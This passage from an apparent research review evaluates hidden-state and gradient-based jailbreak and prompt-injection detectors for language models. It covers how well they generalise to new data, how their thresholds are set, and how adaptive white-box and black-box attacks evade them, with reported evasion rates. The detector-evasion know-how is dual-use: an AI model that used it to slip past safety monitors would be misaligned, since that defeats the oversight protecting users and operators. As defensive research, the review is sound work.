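Each of those probes was trained on only one harmful and one harmless collection. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained on 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary requests and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails, documents or other data that a model processes.

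Fomin's main probe is a logistic regression on a last-layer hidden state. He trained it on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. He compared this with ordinary cross-validation, which also tests on unseen prompts but takes them from the same datasets as the training prompts. The table gives AUROC.

| Model | Familiar datasets | Held-out datasets |
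|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin's probes lose much less accuracy than those tested by Wang and colleagues, probably in part because Fomin's training data was broader. On Llama 3.1 8B, Fomin's probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench prompts without having seen that collection, compared with 41.7% and 15.2% in the earlier study. However, some of the other datasets may contain requests similar to AdvBench's. The probe caught only 42.8% of HarmBench prompts, and its false alarm rate ranged from 0.4% on Dolly to 17.4% on a collection of business emails.

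The probe's average performance over several datasets is therefore a weak predictor of its performance on a new one. Results on the same dataset can also differ sharply between models. The probe caught 98.9% of the prompt injections in one held-out collection on Llama 3.1 8B and none of them on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

Fomin suspected that the probes were partly recognising datasets. A classifier trained to name the dataset from the same hidden states was right 89.1% of the time. He then looked for individual shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. The retention of feature j is

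$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight in a probe trained on all the datasets and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset i is left out. A feature whose weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 0.125, so its value depends almost entirely on that dataset. Among the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama, 14 had a retention below 0.5.

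Removing those 14 features hardly changed the results, so they can't be the main cause of the gap. Fomin also tried to remove information about the datasets directly, by deleting the 16 directions in hidden-state space that best identified the dataset. Performance on held-out data fell by 1.75 points, whereas deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset evidently overlap with those that help detect attacks, so it is hard to remove one without damaging the other.

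Fomin tried seven standard remedies in all, including reweighting the training examples. The best improved results on held-out data by 0.7 points.

He also compared his Llama 3.1 8B probe with detectors that read only text. The table shows the probe's results on held-out datasets, with a strict threshold. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier from Meta, and the judge is Llama 3.1 8B itself, asked whether a prompt is malicious.

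| | Probe | Llama Guard | PromptGuard 2 | Llama 3.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks flagged | 59.5% | 28.9% | 48.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain harmful prompts flagged | 64.7% | 97.4% | 36.7% | 85.8% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 3.7% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 4.4% |

On unfamiliar data, the probe caught twice as many jailbreaks as Llama Guard at a similar false-positive rate. But it did no better on jailbreaks than asking the same model to judge the prompt, and it did worse on plain harmful prompts. Its clearest advantage over the model used as a judge was on injections hidden in data, where the probe caught 53.1% and the judge caught 7.1%.

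### Asking the model to classify the prompt

Wang and colleagues had also found that models recognise harm well when asked, so the probes weren't using information that was available to the models. Three of the models they probed correctly classified between 96.5% and 100% of prompts in each of four collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, combine the two approaches. They append a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its response with "Input is malicious" or "Input is benign". The probe reads the hidden state at the end of this instruction. The software then discards the instruction before the model writes the requested response, and the model answers the original prompt instead.

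Tests of the idea used 13 prompt collections, nine of which contain attacks or harmful requests, and again held out one collection at a time. The table gives averages over those nine.

| | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, with instruction | Detection at 1% FPR, no instruction | Detection at 1% FPR, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 31% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 30% | 35% |
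| Gemma 4 12B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 18% | 42% |

The instruction clearly helps on Llama and Gemma but adds little on Qwen. If AUROC on familiar data is again close to 0.996 on Llama, the instruction closes roughly two fifths of the gap there. The remaining errors matter most at low false-positive rates. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probes with the instruction caught only 43% of WildJailbreak prompts on Llama, 19% on Qwen and 35% on Gemma.

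David and Fomin varied the instruction to find out why it works. Asking the model to read the message carefully changed AUROC by less than a point on all three models. Asking it to sort the input into meaningless classes "A" and "B" worked almost as well as naming the real classes. Most of the gain in AUROC therefore comes from the request to classify, not from the words "malicious" and "benign".

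The real class names matter more when few false alarms are acceptable. On Llama, they raised the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate by 19.6 points on average, while the labels "A" and "B" lowered it by 8.4 points.

Gemma's hidden states suggest one reason for the improvement. David and Fomin computed a separate harmfulness direction for each attack collection. Without an added instruction, these directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.18, so a probe trained on some collections learned little that applied to another. Adding a classification instruction raised the similarity to 0.90. On Llama and Qwen, a difference of means computed from the other collections separated a new one well even without an instruction, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.96. This is encouraging for detectors such as Latent Guard that use differences of means, although those detectors compute their directions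 from far fewer prompts.

Reading more tokens helped about as much as the instruction. On Llama, without the instruction, a probe that read a single token had an AUROC of 0.90, and one that combined readings from every token had an AUROC of 0.934. With the instruction, the every-token probe had an AUROC of 0.952. Much of SALO's advantage also came from finding the strongest signal anywhere in the prompt.

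Despite these gains, the probes may still be learning surface patterns. The "A" and "B" test shows that the instruction doesn't work merely by supplying words associated with attacks, but David and Fomin don't claim that the improved probe detects harmfulness itself. Their collections also contain only single chat messages, so the results may not carry over to long conversations or to agents that use tools.

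### Setting the threshold on a new model

A detector can rank prompts well and still fail because its threshold is wrong for a new model. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) separates the problem of ranking prompts from that of setting the threshold. At each layer in a range, its detector finds the labelled reference prompts most similar to the new prompt and calculates the share that are malicious. It then averages these shares across the layers. Unlike MTK, which looks for unusual neighbour patterns and needs no attack examples, SALLIE uses about 20,000 malicious and 45,000 harmless examples, including images.

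Azov and colleagues chose the detector's settings, including the number of neighbours and the range of layers, on other models and then applied them to Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from 2026. They rebuilt the reference set from Gemma 4's own hidden states. With the old threshold, F1 was 0.62 on text and 0.68 on images. Choosing a new threshold on separate validation prompts raised these scores to 0.79 and 0.98.

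The scores for images were therefore good, and only the threshold was wrong. On text, recalibrating closed less than half of the gap to a perfect score. For SmolVLM2, another small model, none of the shared settings that Azov and colleagues tried kept false alarms low enough.

A detector calibrated on one set of prompts may also have a different false-positive rate on another. On the model Phi-3.5, with settings chosen for that model, SALLIE flagged 0.5% of harmless text prompts in the test set, five times its calibration target of 0.1%.

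The text results only partly test how well the detector handles new attacks. The jailbreaks come from StrongREJECT, a separate benchmark, but the text prompt injections come from a collection that also supplied training examples. The individual prompts differ from those used in training, but Fomin's results show how much a detector can benefit from training on other prompts from the same source.

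### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

To compare several detectors, Zhang and colleagues, who developed MTK, set each threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts from Dolly, then replaced those prompts with pseudo-malicious ones from OR-Bench. The attacks were GCG prompts. They repeated the test after adding pseudo-malicious prompts, labelled harmless, to each competing detector's training data, and the arrows in the table show the change.

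| | Attacks flagged | Pseudo-malicious prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | 90% → 85% | 12% → 8% |
| GradSafe | 71% → 67% | 9% → 8% |
| HSF | 38% → 23% | 32% → 27% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% → 80% | 6% → 4% |
| SmoothLLM | 95% → 81% | 4% → 2% |
| SelfDefend | 99% → 99% | 55% → 26% |
| MTK | 95% | 2% |

Gradient Cuff flagged pseudo-malicious prompts, which are harmless but contain alarming words, more than twice as often as ordinary prompts. GradSafe flagged them about twice as often, and HiddenDetect only slightly more often. HSF did worst of the detectors that read the model's internals, flagging pseudo-malicious prompts almost as often as real attacks. HSF is a trained probe on the last layer, so its result agrees with the findings of Wang and colleagues. However, Zhang and colleagues gave HSF only the final token's hidden state, while its developers used up to eight tokens.

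The high rate for SelfDefend, which relies on GPT-3.5's judgement of the text, shows that the problem isn't limited to internal signals.

For nearly every detector, adding pseudo-malicious prompts to the calibration data reduced false alarms but also reduced detection. For example, suppose an operator calibrates on 200 ordinary prompts, ten of which (5%) score above the threshold, then adds 200 pseudo-malicious prompts, 24 of which score above it. The combined rate is 34 out of 400, or 8.5%. To return to 5%, the operator has to raise the threshold until only 20 prompts score above it, and any attacks that score between the old and new thresholds go undetected.

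Adjusting a trained classifier's boundary involves the same trade-off. If pseudo-malicious prompts and attacks have similar hidden states, a change that lets the harmless prompts through also lets some attacks through. The trade-off is mild when the two groups are mostly separate, as with HiddenDetect, and severe when they overlap. More data can solve the problem only if the detector measures something that distinguishes the groups.

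### Was the comparison fair to the other detectors?

MTK had an advantage in this test because a quarter of its harmless reference prompts, the pseudo-malicious ones, come from OR-Bench, which also supplied the test prompts. This overlap and the AdvBench prompts among MTK's harmful references both contradict the paper's statement that the bank and the test prompts come from different datasets. The individual prompts may all be different, but they probably share a recognisable style because one language model wrote most of OR-Bench's prompts.

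The fairer comparison is therefore with the other detectors after they were also given pseudo-malicious prompts. MTK still does best, with 2% false alarms and 95% detection, compared with 4% and 80% for HiddenDetect, 8% and 85% for Gradient Cuff, and 2% and 81% for SmoothLLM.

The evaluation lacks a control that tests MTK without the OR-Bench prompts. A related experiment suggests that the mixture of prompts in the bank matters. When Zhang and colleagues built the bank from one harmless and one harmful collection, MTK's AUROC on Llama 2 averaged 0.880, compared with 0.940 for the full mixture. That experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the pseudo-malicious prompts. Testing the standard bank on XSTest would be a better check, because XSTest's prompts were written independently of OR-Bench.

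Zhang and colleagues also kept only OR-Bench prompts that the model didn't refuse. They argue that one can't expect a detector based on the model's internal state to recognise the refused ones as harmless. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring the extra harm a detector causes, since the user would have received a refusal anyway. But it removes the kind of prompt that Gradient Cuff's first step blocks, so 12% probably understates how often Gradient Cuff flags harmless prompts like those in OR-Bench.

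Gradient Cuff's results in the paper are also hard to reconcile with one another. If a detector catches 90% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, it must catch at least 90% at every higher false-positive rate. Its AUROC on those prompts therefore can't be lower than

$$0.90 \times (1 - 0.05) = 0.855.$$

But the paper's main comparison gives Gradient Cuff an AUROC of 0.570 for GCG on Llama 2. The harmless prompts in that comparison came mainly from ToxicChat instead of Dolly, which could explain some of the difference. SmoothLLM has a similar discrepancy, with 95% detection in one test and an AUROC of 0.551 in the other. Both methods sample the model's answers, so the model's own refusals may have counted as detections in the first test but not in the second.

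The threshold is also unclear. The main text describes calibration to a 5% false-positive rate, but an appendix lists a fixed gradient-norm threshold of 100 for Gradient Cuff. Hu and colleagues used 429 on Llama 2.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. With 500 pseudo-malicious prompts, the gap between 12% for Gradient Cuff and 9% for GradSafe could easily be chance, though the gap between 6% for HiddenDetect and 2% for MTK probably isn't.

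The pattern is similar for models that accept images. HiddenDetect flagged 23.4% of harmless but alarming text-image combinations on LLaVA and 11.5% on Qwen-VL, while MTK flagged 1.4% and 7.3%, respectively. MTK's bank again included examples from the benchmark used for testing.

### Who ran the tests, and on which models

Much of the evidence about Gradient Cuff outside its original paper comes from the SelfGrader, SafeQuant, HiddenDetect and MTK papers, each of which proposes a competing detector. The last three also tested GradSafe, as did the JBShield paper. The multi-turn study of GradSafe shares some authors with the original GradSafe paper.

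Developers have little reason to tune a rival's detector carefully, and the results they report vary widely. On Llama 3 8B, Gradient Cuff caught most attacks in the *SelfGrader* tests but ranked prompts worse than chance in the MTK paper. Both results could be correct if Gradient Cuff flags a large share of harmful and harmless prompts alike on that model, but an operator can't tell from them how well a carefully calibrated version would perform.

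Wang and colleagues had no competing detector to promote, which makes their criticism of probes more credible. Fomin and David work for Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, but many of their results are unfavourable to the probes they study. None of these three probe studies tests Gradient Cuff or GradSafe.

The probe was also tested on newer and larger models, and neither newness nor size solved the problem. On held-out datasets, Fomin's probe had an AUROC of 0.910 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, almost the same as with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Its performance dropped most on the two Qwen3.5 models, which are newer than the Llama models but also smaller.

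David and Fomin ran Qwen3.5 9B in its reasoning mode, in which the model reasons before it answers. Their probe ranked prompts from new collections at least as well in this mode as on the other two models before they added the instruction. But the probe reads the prompt before the reasoning starts, so the result doesn't show whether useful signals appear during the reasoning.

Gradient Cuff and GradSafe depend on the reply, so reasoning could affect them more. A reasoning model might write "I cannot" while considering a request and then answer it, or use refusal phrases while discussing the risks of a harmless request. Gradient Cuff checks replies against a list of such phrases, so it would count both cases as refusals unless the operator removed the reasoning first. GradSafe computes its gradient for a reply that begins with "Sure", but a reasoning model would normally begin with its reasoning.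 The two-anchor version of GradSafe worked well on Qwen3, which can run with or without reasoning, though that test used XSTest's undisguised requests.

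## What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

Most of the attacks in the tests described so far were designed to get past a model's safety training, without a detector in mind. A determined attacker whose prompts keep getting blocked will change them, and may learn how the detector works. Security researchers therefore want adaptive tests, in which the tester designs an attack against the specific defence.

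In earlier work on classifiers, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Their paper, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, reports that they got past all thirteen, although almost all of the original papers had included adaptive tests, which use attacks designed for the specific defence. A common mistake in those tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those the developers had tried and needed no new techniques. The developers of twelve of the defences accepted the results, and the other team didn't reply.

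Results on adversarial images don't apply directly to jailbreaks. Text is harder to optimise than an image because a token can't change by a small amount. But an attacker can rewrite a whole prompt, while an adversarial image has to stay close to the original.

### What the attacker can see

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. The weakest attacker considered here sees only the service's replies, including its rejections. A stronger one also sees the detector's score for each prompt. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients and knows everything about the detector, including its threshold.

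White-box access is a reasonable assumption when a company runs an open-weight model behind a published detector, because an attacker can practise on a copy. An attacker who runs the model on their own computer can switch the detector off, so they don't need to evade it. White-box attacks can also matter for models the attacker can't inspect, because suffixes optimised on one model sometimes work on others. If a detector survives a white-box attack, its protection doesn't depend on secrecy.

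Not all developers assume that the attacker knows the detector. *TrajGuard* (2026) presents a detector that follows the hidden states while the model writes its answer, and tests it against attackers with only partial access. *TrajGuard* acknowledges that a white-box attacker could in theory evade the detector, and calls this an open challenge for defences based on hidden states.

### Gradient Cuff's own test

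Hu and colleagues tested Gradient Cuff against adaptive versions of PAIR, TAP and GCG. The PAIR and TAP attackers saw only the protected model's responses. The GCG attacker had white-box access and knew the details of Gradient Cuff. The table shows the share of prompts refused, again including the model's own refusals.

| | Llama 2: ordinary attack | Llama 2: adaptive attack | Vicuna: ordinary attack | Vicuna: adaptive attack |
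|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 77.0% | 77.8% | 69.4% | 35.6% |
| TAP | 95.0% | 89.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| GCG | 98.8% | 98.6% | 89.2% | 88.0% |

Adaptive PAIR more than doubled the share of prompts that got through on Vicuna, from 30.6% to 64.4%. With 100 prompts per attack, the other changes are small enough to be chance, including the five-point fall for TAP on Llama 2.

Adaptive GCG lowered the gradient norms, but rarely by enough to evade the detector, which is why it achieved so little. Each arrow in the table shows the change from ordinary GCG prompts to adaptive ones.

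| | Detection threshold | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 429 | 862 → 693 | 1013 → 930 | 1013 → 1013 |
| Vicuna | 131 | 558 → 375 | 876 → 636 | 1003 → 867 |

On Vicuna, the adaptive suffixes were still very fragile. Three quarters of the adaptive prompts had norms of at least 375, nearly three times the threshold. The median norm, 636, corresponds to a typical change of about 63 percentage points in the refusal rate when the embeddings move.

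### Why the attacker with less access did more damage

A white-box attacker can do anything an attacker with less access can, including run PAIR, so extra access should never make an attack less effective. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) warns that when an attack without gradients beats one that uses them, the defence may only be making the gradients useless to the attacker.

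Nobody can compute the exact gradient of Gradient Cuff's score, so a GCG attacker has to optimise a substitute. The small change in the GCG results is therefore weak evidence that Gradient Cuff resists white-box attackers. The PAIR result is a better estimate of what such an attacker could achieve on Vicuna, but it is only a lower limit.

The form of the attack probably matters too. Hu and colleagues note that a GCG suffix that still works when the embeddings are perturbed is much harder to find. PAIR's prompts depend less on their exact tokens and may also have started closer to the detection threshold, since Gradient Cuff caught fewer of them, but the published gradient norms cover only GCG.

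TAP doesn't fit this explanation well, because it works much like PAIR, yet its adaptive version made almost no difference on Vicuna. This could partly be because results vary between runs, as both attacks depend on another language model's random outputs. Hu and colleagues' comparison with other defences implies that a perplexity filter refused 38% of the adaptive TAP prompts on Vicuna and 18% of the ordinary ones, although the adaptive attack wasn't aimed at that filter. If two runs of TAP can differ that much, one run of adaptive PAIR isn't enough to show how large the drop would usually be.

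The number of harmful answers is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues scored the adaptive attacks with their list of refusal phrases and used GPT-4 to check only the ordinary attacks. Some of the 64.4% of PAIR prompts that got through may have received useless or harmless answers.

Gradient Cuff still refused nearly twice as many of the adaptive PAIR prompts on Vicuna as SmoothLLM (18.6%) or the perplexity filter (19.6%), even though the attack targeted Gradient Cuff.

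### A white-box test of five detectors

Zhang and colleagues, who developed MTK, ran the broadest adaptive test. They adapted GCG separately to MTK, HiddenDetect, HSF, GradSafe and SaP, and gave the attacker full access to the model and the detector. SaP learns a many-sided boundary around safe hidden states at one layer and flags prompts that fall outside it. They didn't test Gradient Cuff, although they list it as robust to adaptive attacks in their overview of existing detectors.

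The table shows the share of attack prompts flagged at a target false-positive rate of 5%, and the evasion success rate (eASR). The first column comes from a separate test with ordinary GCG prompts.

| | Llama 2: ordinary GCG flagged | Llama 2: adaptive GCG flagged | Llama 2: eASR | Vicuna: adaptive GCG flagged | Vicuna: eASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0.78 | 0% | 0.90 |
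| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0.62 | 0% | 0.92 |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0.48 | 0% | 0.90 |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0.50 | 0% | 0.81 |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 0.17 | 85% | 0.13 |

For HiddenDetect on Llama 2, 81% of the adaptive prompts led to a harmful answer and the detector flagged 4%, so the eASR was 0.81 × (1 − 0.04) = 0.78. The average eASR over the four detectors other than MTK was 0.60 on Llama 2 and 0.88 on Vicuna.

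None of the four detectors flagged any attack prompts on Vicuna, but they flagged between 4% and 8% of the harmless ones, so the jailbreaks scored as safer than ordinary requests. A small change to the threshold wouldn't fix that.

MTK's lead doesn't depend on the assumption behind the eASR formula. However much the successful and detected attacks overlap, at most 24% of the attacks on Llama 2 both succeeded and escaped MTK. For HSF, which had the lowest eASR of the other four, the figure is at least 39%.

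MTK's own figures are less certain than they look. Zhang and colleagues tried 27 versions of the attack on MTK with Llama 2 and report an average detection rate of 85%. Six versions never obtained a harmful answer, and each counts as 100% detection. An attacker would use the version that works best, so the highest eASR, 0.19, is more relevant than the average of 0.07.

Each run may also have used only a small number of prompts. The paper describes a test with 500 attack prompts, but most of the detection rates in the 27 runs, including the 76% in the table, match a whole number of prompts out of 21. If each run used 21 prompts, the true rate behind the 76% could easily be between 55% and 90%.

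### RTV's own test

Derya and Sunar tailored an attack to JBShield that got harmful answers from Llama 3 8B in up to 53.4% of cases at JBShield's standard calibration size. Their own detector, RTV, flagged all 164 of the prompts they built this way, at a false-positive rate of 5%. But they had designed RTV after studying how those prompts behave, so this result is little evidence of how well RTV would detect prompts from an attacker who is trying to evade it.

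The next attack targeted RTV itself, and the attacker knew its refusal directions, calibration statistics and threshold. Two versions of the attack, each tried on 100 prompts, succeeded 4% and 7% of the time. At that sample size, the true rate for the more successful version could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

The better version needed an average of 514.5 search steps per prompt, 13 times as many as the 39.6 for the attack on JBShield. Much of that difference came from failed searches, which ran for up to 600 steps. Successful attempts averaged 181 steps, less than five times the JBShield figure. An attacker who gave up early on difficult prompts could therefore find the few easy ones with fairly little searching.

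The 7% figure also applies only to attacks that append an optimised suffix. RTV missed 42% of PAIR prompts even though they weren't adapted to evade it. Llama 3 would probably refuse some of those prompts anyway, but an attacker who knows the detector also knows which published attacks it often misses.

### Do the attacker's two goals conflict?

Derya and Sunar attribute RTV's resistance to a conflict between the attacker's goals. The attacker has to suppress the model's refusal to get an answer, while also making the prompt's hidden states match those of a harmless prompt across three layers and five tokens to escape RTV. They argue that suppressing refusal pushes the hidden states away from the harmless pattern, so an attacker can rarely do both.

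The main evidence is that about 95% of the time, the attacks stopped the model from refusing, but they rarely got past RTV. Every prompt that got past RTV also avoided a refusal, so evading RTV was harder for these attacks than preventing a refusal.

However, that doesn't show that the goals conflict. Ordinary harmless prompts routinely meet both, since the model answers them and RTV lets them through. In Derya and Sunar's measurements at layer 18, harmless prompts lie on one side of the refusal direction and plain harmful prompts on the other. Suppressing the refusal of a harmful prompt should therefore move it towards the harmless side at that layer, which is also what evading RTV requires. If the goals conflicted, we would also expect some prompts to escape RTV only because the attack had stopped working, but there were none.

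A simpler explanation is that controlling 15 readings at once is hard, especially at deep layers. The prompts built against JBShield drifted back towards the harmful group by layer 32. This makes evasion difficult for one kind of search, but a better search might succeed.

The argument is more convincing when it is based on content instead of refusal. If a jailbreak's hidden states were identical to a harmless prompt's, the model would give a harmless answer. A detector that compares whole hidden states, as MTK does, might therefore give an attacker fewer ways to evade it than one that measures only the refusal direction.

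The MTK results give this some support. The two versions of the attack with the lowest detection rates, 29% and 52%, obtained harmful answers only 21% and 38% of the time, so hiding the prompt from the detector seems to have weakened the attack. But several other versions obtained no harmful answers even though MTK always detected them, so the low success rates may only show that some of the attacks were poor.

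Even the content argument has limits, because an attacker's prompt only has to look harmless by the measures the detector uses. The persuasion prompts that Zhao and colleagues studied moved the model's internal representation towards harmless, and the model still answered them. Derya and Sunar report that Bailey and colleagues, who had direct access to the embeddings, evaded leading hidden-state defences, including some that use Mahalanobis distance.

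SALO, built by Hu, Wang and colleagues, relies on the fact that a suffix can't change the hidden states of the request before it, however much the attacker knows. The attacker can still change those states by rewriting the request.

### Hard to evade, or hard to differentiate?

MTK may resist attacks more because of its mathematics than because of what it measures. Its ranks change in jumps, so an attacker can't calculate a gradient that shows how to lower the anomaly score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they used three substitute goals that an attacker could optimise. If a substitute is a poor match for the detector's real decision, the attack can fail even when it optimises the substitute successfully.

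Tramèr and colleagues found both problems in their review. Some defences had survived only because the testers optimised the wrong quantity. Others were hard to differentiate, and attacks that used no gradients worked better against them. Zhang and colleagues tested MTK only against versions of GCG, which uses gradients. Testing it against gradient-free attacks would also be useful, because the attack that weakened Gradient Cuff used only the model's replies.

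The four failures are consistent with this objection, since an attacker can compute gradients through all four detectors' scores. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the failures to detectors relying on only one or a few layers, which lets an attacker hide the signal in other layers. This may be right for HiddenDetect, SaP and HSF. But covering every layer is evidently not enough, since GradSafe uses gradients from all of the model's layers and its detection rate still fell to 12% on Llama 2 and zero on Vicuna.

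RTV is the best evidence that a detector can withstand an attacker who knows how it works. Its score is fully differentiable, so the attacker could optimise against it directly, but the attack succeeded only 7% of the time. Missing gradients can't explain this result, though they could explain MTK's. However, the detector's designers ran the test themselves, and on only one model.

### What a defender's own test can establish

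A successful attack is strong evidence that a detector can be evaded, whoever ran it. As long as Zhang and colleagues ran HiddenDetect, SaP, HSF and GradSafe properly, their results show that an attacker with full access can evade these detectors. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that a detector is robust, because it shows only that one team's attempt didn't work.

Incentives make this difference larger. Researchers who propose a detector have good reason to attack its rivals hard, and less reason to keep looking for a way past their own. Zhang and colleagues built the attacks on both the competing detectors and MTK, and Derya and Sunar did the same with JBShield and RTV. Each team may have worked equally hard against all the detectors it tested, but readers can't check how many ideas it considered and dropped. The gap between MTK and the other four detectors is so large that differences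 in effort probably don't explain all of it.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) reports several adaptive tests, including one in which an attacker altered the embeddings of 20 prompts to lower the detector's score. None escaped detection, which would have required a score below zero. The average fell only from 3.681 to 3.675. The paper attributes this to a margin much larger than the changes the attacker was allowed to make. That may be right, but an attack that barely moves the score provides almost no evidence about how the detector would handle a stronger one. A more useful test would allow larger changes until the attack began to work, and report how large they had to be.

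The tests also cover few kinds of attack. Those on MTK, RTV and the four failed detectors all used versions of GCG, and only Gradient Cuff's adaptive test included readable attacks. A perplexity filter mostly misses readable attacks, but it might stop many of the GCG prompts before they reached the detector. Hu and colleagues found that, of the defences they compared, such a filter worked best against adaptive GCG. Running one alongside a hidden-state detector would help an operator, at least until the attacker adapts to both.

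The models were also small. Gradient Cuff and the five detectors in the MTK paper were tested against adaptive attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Vicuna, and RTV on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Larger models might represent harm more clearly, which would help the detector. They might also give attackers more ways to phrase a request that the model still understands. These results can't show which effect is stronger.

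Outside testers can make up for some of these weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence from Anthropic that includes probes on hidden states. The researchers had people try to break it, with support from HackerOne, a company that organises outside security testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, also attacked versions of the system. Human testers, unlike a fixed attack algorithm, can change tactics when an approach fails, and outside organisations have less reason to stop early.

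## What do these detectors cost, and are any in use?

Google and Anthropic have built hidden-state probes into safeguards for their own models, and low cost is a main reason. A detector runs on every prompt, and nearly all prompts are harmless, so most of the money spent on detection goes to checking harmless ones. The amount of computation varies enormously between detectors.

| Detector | Extra work per prompt | Access it requires |
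|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | 10 sampled answers if the first step refuses, otherwise 110 | Changing token embeddings |
| GradSafe | One forward and one backward pass through the model | Computing gradients on the weights |
| Hidden-state detectors | A small calculation on vectors the model computes anyway | Reading hidden states |

### Running time and memory

Hu and colleagues timed Gradient Cuff by running it ten times on a single query. On Vicuna, it raised the average time from 0.41 to 4.59 seconds and peak memory from 26.1 to 42.4 GB. SmoothLLM with the same number of model calls was almost as slow, at 4.24 seconds, while a perplexity filter took 0.44 seconds and used no extra memory.

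Llama 2 normally took 0.42 seconds. A prompt that Gradient Cuff rejected in its first step took 2.3 times as long, and running all 110 samples in one batch took 11.2 times as long. Stopping early saves little time in practice, because the first step rejected only 1.2% of harmless prompts and nearly every ordinary user would wait for all 110 samples.

The factor of 11.2 also understates the load on a busy service. Batching is fast because it uses graphics card capacity that a single query leaves idle. If other users' queries already fill that capacity, 110 samples use capacity that could have served roughly 110 people. However, an answer that takes 0.4 seconds must be short, and an operator who kept the samples that short would add about four seconds to an answer that might take 20 seconds anyway.

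GradSafe generates no text, so it should need much less computation than Gradient Cuff. A backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass, so the two together take about three times as much as a forward pass alone. Memory is the bigger obstacle, because the gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 13 GB at the usual 16-bit precision. Training software normally adds up the gradients of all the prompts in a batch, but GradSafe needs each prompt's gradient separately, so it can't easily process many users' prompts together.

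Hidden-state detectors need far less computation. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the hidden states by a weight and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that probing all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 entries per hidden state takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would take about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

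Detectors that compare a prompt with stored examples need more computation than a linear probe. Zhang and colleagues call MTK lightweight and stress that training it takes very few resources, though they say the same of Gradient Cuff. When it runs on Llama 2, MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 references at 32 layers, which is 51,200 comparisons of 4,096 numbers each. That is about 3% of the computation the model does for a single token.

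SALLIE searches about 65,000 reference examples, which can take noticeable time. For a text prompt of 1,000 tokens, Azov and colleagues measured 217 milliseconds on Gemma 3, 712 on Phi-3.5 and 260 on SmolVLM2. Those times include the forward pass, which the model has to make anyway if it is also answering the prompt. For images, the total was between 0.5 and 2 seconds, excluding the time to encode the image. On Gemma 3 the search alone took about a second, but compressing the hidden states to 64 numbers cut that to under 50 milliseconds with almost the same accuracy. JailGuard, which generates eight answers per input, took about 12.9 seconds in a different computing environment.

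The classification instruction that David and Fomin add after the user's message also adds little overhead. It is 29 tokens long, and the model doesn't have to process the prompt again because it caches its intermediate results for earlier tokens. Based on earlier work, David and Fomin estimate that the instruction takes a few extra megabytes of memory.

### Who can run them

Like Gradient Cuff, GradSafe and the hidden-state detectors need access that only the model's operator has. The operator can be a company with its own closed model or one that hosts an open-weight model, but not a customer who only exchanges text with someone else's model.

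Azov and colleagues suggest that such a customer could first pass prompts through a small open-weight model and read that model's hidden states, but they didn't test this. The customer would have to pay to run a second model on every prompt. The detector would also lose its main advantage over an outside reader, since a small model may fail to decode a disguised prompt that the larger one can.

### Google's probes and the problem of long inputs

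*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes are meant to detect requests that would help with cyberattacks, whether or not the user has disguised them. These requests are hard to identify because harmless security questions, and even ordinary programming requests, can look much like them.

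Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains a harmful request of 100 tokens that score 5 each, while all the other tokens score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 a harmless prompt would get.

Taking the highest token score instead of the average finds the request but causes more false alarms as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in a million scores 5 by chance, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of containing one, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

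The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest:

$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}.$$

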